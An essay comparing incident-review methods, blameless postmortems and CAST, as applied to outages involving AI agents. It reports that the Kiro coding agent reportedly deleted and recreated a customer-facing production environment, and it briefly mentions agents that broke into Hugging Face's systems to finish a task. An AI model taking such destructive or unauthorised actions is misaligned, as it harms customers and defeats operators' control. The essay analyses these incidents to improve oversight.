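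In Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, an engineer applies the early steps of CAST to a software outage that lasted almost two hours. The support team had told the customer that the root cause was turning on one setting while another was active. Both settings had been reasonable responses to that customer's requests. The CAST timeline begins years earlier, with a component that developers had designed quickly for an early customer. The analysis also raises questions such as whether engineers routinely changed these settings without consulting anyone, and why one service could wait indefinitely for another.

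### Two reviews of the Kiro outage

The public facts about the Kiro outage are enough to begin both kinds of review. A template with one root-cause field, based on Amazon's statements, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Impact | AWS Cost Explorer interrupted in one region, for 13 hours according to employees |
| Root cause | A misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
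| Repairs | Correct the role and require peer review for production access |

The employees who spoke to the Financial Times would probably have named a different root cause, that engineers let an agent act without a second person's approval. When there is only one field for the root cause, reviewers have to choose between these explanations.

A CAST table can include both. This one draws on Amazon's statements and the employees' account reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

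| Controller | Responsible for | What it did | Feedback it had | What it believed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | The engineers' task, which isn't public | Deleted and recreated the environment, according to employees | Unknown | Unknown, including whether it knew that customers used the environment |
| The engineer | Supervising Kiro | Let it work without intervening, according to an employee | Unknown, including whether Kiro asked for permission | Unknown, including whether the engineer knew how broad the permissions were |
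| The permission system | Limiting access to production | Allowed the change | Unknown, including whether anyone audited the role | Its settings gave Kiro the operator's permissions; why the role was so broad is unknown |
| The approval process | Having a second person check changes | Didn't stop the change | Apparently none, since no second person reviewed it | Unknown, including whether the rules exempted this change or the engineers bypassed them |

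Even the deletion is uncertain, because Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it in its statement, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.

Most of the important cells are unknown, but a reviewer can use them to decide what to find out, and different answers would call for different repairs. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. The engineer may therefore have approved the deletion or allowed such actions in advance.

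| If the reviewers found that | They could |
|---|---|
| Kiro couldn't tell that customers used the environment | Give it live usage data and block deletions when the data is missing |
| The engineer approved an unclear request | Make the request list what Kiro will delete and who uses it |
| The engineer had allowed deletions in advance | Make Kiro ask before every deletion in production |
| The role had been too broad for months | Audit roles regularly and give agents narrower ones |
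| The rules exempted the change from a second approval | Remove the exemption |
| The engineers bypassed the rules | Enforce the rules in software |

Amazon's mandatory peer review would address the last two rows and perhaps catch some of the other problems, but it wouldn't give Kiro better information. Amazon's public statement is only part of its review. The Decoder reports that the company posted an internal postmortem and introduced staff training, and Amazon says its Correction of Error process examines incidents whether or not they affected customers. Its own engineers may have filled in many of the unknown cells.

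A full CAST review would also include Amazon's managers and examine what they had told engineers about speed and the use of AI tools. James Andersen, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, says some of his clients' developers are under pressure to deliver faster and give AI too much freedom. He wasn't talking about AWS, so reviewers would still need to find out whether the same was true there.

One drawback of CAST is that it identifies more problems than a company can fix and doesn't rank them. A team that reviews every small outage this way may stop doing the reviews properly. Entropic Thoughts recommends analysing fewer accidents in more depth, which seems sensible, although a company would still need a brief record of the others to notice repeats.

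### Applying these methods to agents

Reviewers can't interview an agent as they would a colleague, but the trace gives them part of what Allspaw wants. It may be better than an engineer's memory, since he notes that people often misremember a stressful outage. The trace is less useful for establishing what the agent expected, and the agent's later explanation is weak evidence. CAST partly avoids this problem because it already covers automatic controllers. Reviewers can examine the agent's inputs, rerun it, and interview the people who wrote its instructions and chose its permissions.

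An agent also has no career to protect, so Allspaw's argument about fear doesn't apply to it. Google's argument that a company can't "fix" people is weaker for agents, because a vendor can retrain a model and an engineer can change a prompt the same day. Reviewers can therefore say plainly that the agent made a bad decision.

Attributing an outage to "agent error" can end an investigation as early as attributing it to "human error" does. Adding "be careful in production" to the agent's prompt is much like telling engineers to make fewer mistakes. Reviewers also need honest accounts from the engineers who worked with the agent, and blame could still hurt those engineers' careers.

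It is also less safe to assume that an agent's action made sense at the time. People can usually imagine why a colleague did something, but Hochstein argues that agents pursue goals in ways people wouldn't expect. He cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. People would think it unreasonable for a colleague to attack security systems to finish a task. Hochstein thinks more capable models will be harder to understand, and says he has "no idea" how people will respond to an agent's role in a bad outage.

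A defender of blameless review could reply that the assumption is a working rule for investigators. It makes them look for reasons before they condemn anyone, and they can drop it if the trace shows that the agent had the crucial fact and ignored it. This works if reviewers are willing to drop it. Leveson's model is safer because it doesn't assume that the controller decided well.

The most serious objection to blameless review is that it can protect the powerful. It was meant to protect engineers whose employers could fire them. A vendor that sold an unsafe agent, or a manager who gave it broad permissions to save money, doesn't need the same protection. If reviewers write only that "the system" allowed the deletion, the vendor and the manager don't have to explain their decisions.

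Defenders have good replies to part of this criticism. Allspaw says engineers remain accountable, because they have to explain what happened and help prevent a repeat. Google wants every repair to have a named owner. CAST is also more likely than a single root-cause field to identify managers' part in an incident, since it covers what they were responsible for and what they knew.

But the reviewers decide whom to include. The Entropic Thoughts review left out the customer's systems because the engineer didn't expect the customer to be able to improve them. A company could likewise leave out its model vendor because it can't inspect the model or interview the people who trained it. The vendor would then appear in the review only as the maker of a tool that somebody misused.

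People can also remove a factor before others see it. According to Fortune, an internal Amazon document about outages of its shopping site first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported that the reference was removed before the meeting about the outages. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, so the deletion may have corrected a mistake. Keeping the earlier draft with a reason for the change would let readers judge whether it did.

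A reasonable compromise is to write blamelessly about the people who operated the agent, describe the agent's decisions bluntly, and always list the vendor and the managers who set the agent's permissions as controllers. If the vendor won't answer questions, the reviewers should mark those cells as unknown.

### When someone has to be named

Some readers of a review need to know who was responsible. A contract may entitle a customer to a refund unless the customer caused the outage. An insurer has to decide whether a policy covers the loss and whether it can recover the money from someone else. In the Entropic Thoughts case, the customer asked for an analysis and received a letter that named a root cause, apologised and guaranteed that the problem wouldn't recur. The engineer who wrote the account thinks customers generally want an admission of blame rather than a real analysis.

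A company can write a separate document for these purposes, but opposing lawyers may still be able to obtain the internal review. If they can, engineers may again hold back details, this time because they fear a lawsuit rather than punishment.

Some laws also require a company to consider cause. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act was amended in July 2026, so these deadlines may have changed.

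The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendment postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty is in a different chapter of the Act, and it is less clear whether its start date also moved. This may matter little, because the duty covers only high-risk systems.

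The amendment also affects who receives the reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious-incident reports. A vendor that builds an agent on its own model might therefore have to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The ticket shop's restart agent would almost certainly not be high-risk, but an agent that served as a safety component of an electricity grid could be. Even then, the 2024 text requires a likely causal link, not a single root cause, so a provider could report that the agent's restart and the grid's weak design both contributed.

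### Evidence that reviews prevent repeats

There is little good evidence that any of these methods reduces repeat incidents. Google says "with confidence" that its investment in reviews has led to fewer outages, but gives no figures. Its best example is the disk-erasing accident. A similar incident three years later took some machines of the same kind out of service, but Google says the repairs from the first review "dramatically reduced" the second incident's blast radius and rate.

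This shows that acting on a review can help, but not that the review helped because it was blameless. A review that named a culprit could have proposed the same technical limits. The first review also didn't prevent a second, similar incident, though it made that incident smaller.

Leveson says scientific comparisons of her methods are only beginning. The one she considers most useful tests STPA, a related method for finding hazards before an accident. At a fertiliser plant, a team using HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method, produced 436 recommendations but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that knew nothing about the fire found the flaw using STPA, with less than half the people and time the HAZOP team had used.

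The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so the comparison was unlikely to favour HAZOP. The study also covers only one plant and doesn't test whether CAST reviews prevent repeat incidents.

The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) says international regulators in older industries have also expressed concern about organisations' ability to learn from incidents and want more rigorous analysis of underlying causes.

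Repeat incidents are hard to count reliably. If blameless reviews make people more willing to report problems, the number of recorded incidents may rise even as the service improves. Serious repeats are also rare, so a change in their number may be due to chance. If a company had ten in the year before it changed its review method and five in the year after, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time.

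A large company could run a better test by randomly assigning outages to a root-cause template or a CAST review and comparing how often the weaknesses found by each method contributed to later outages. It would have to judge later outages by the same standard in both groups, since a CAST review lists more weaknesses and so has more chances to match a later outage.
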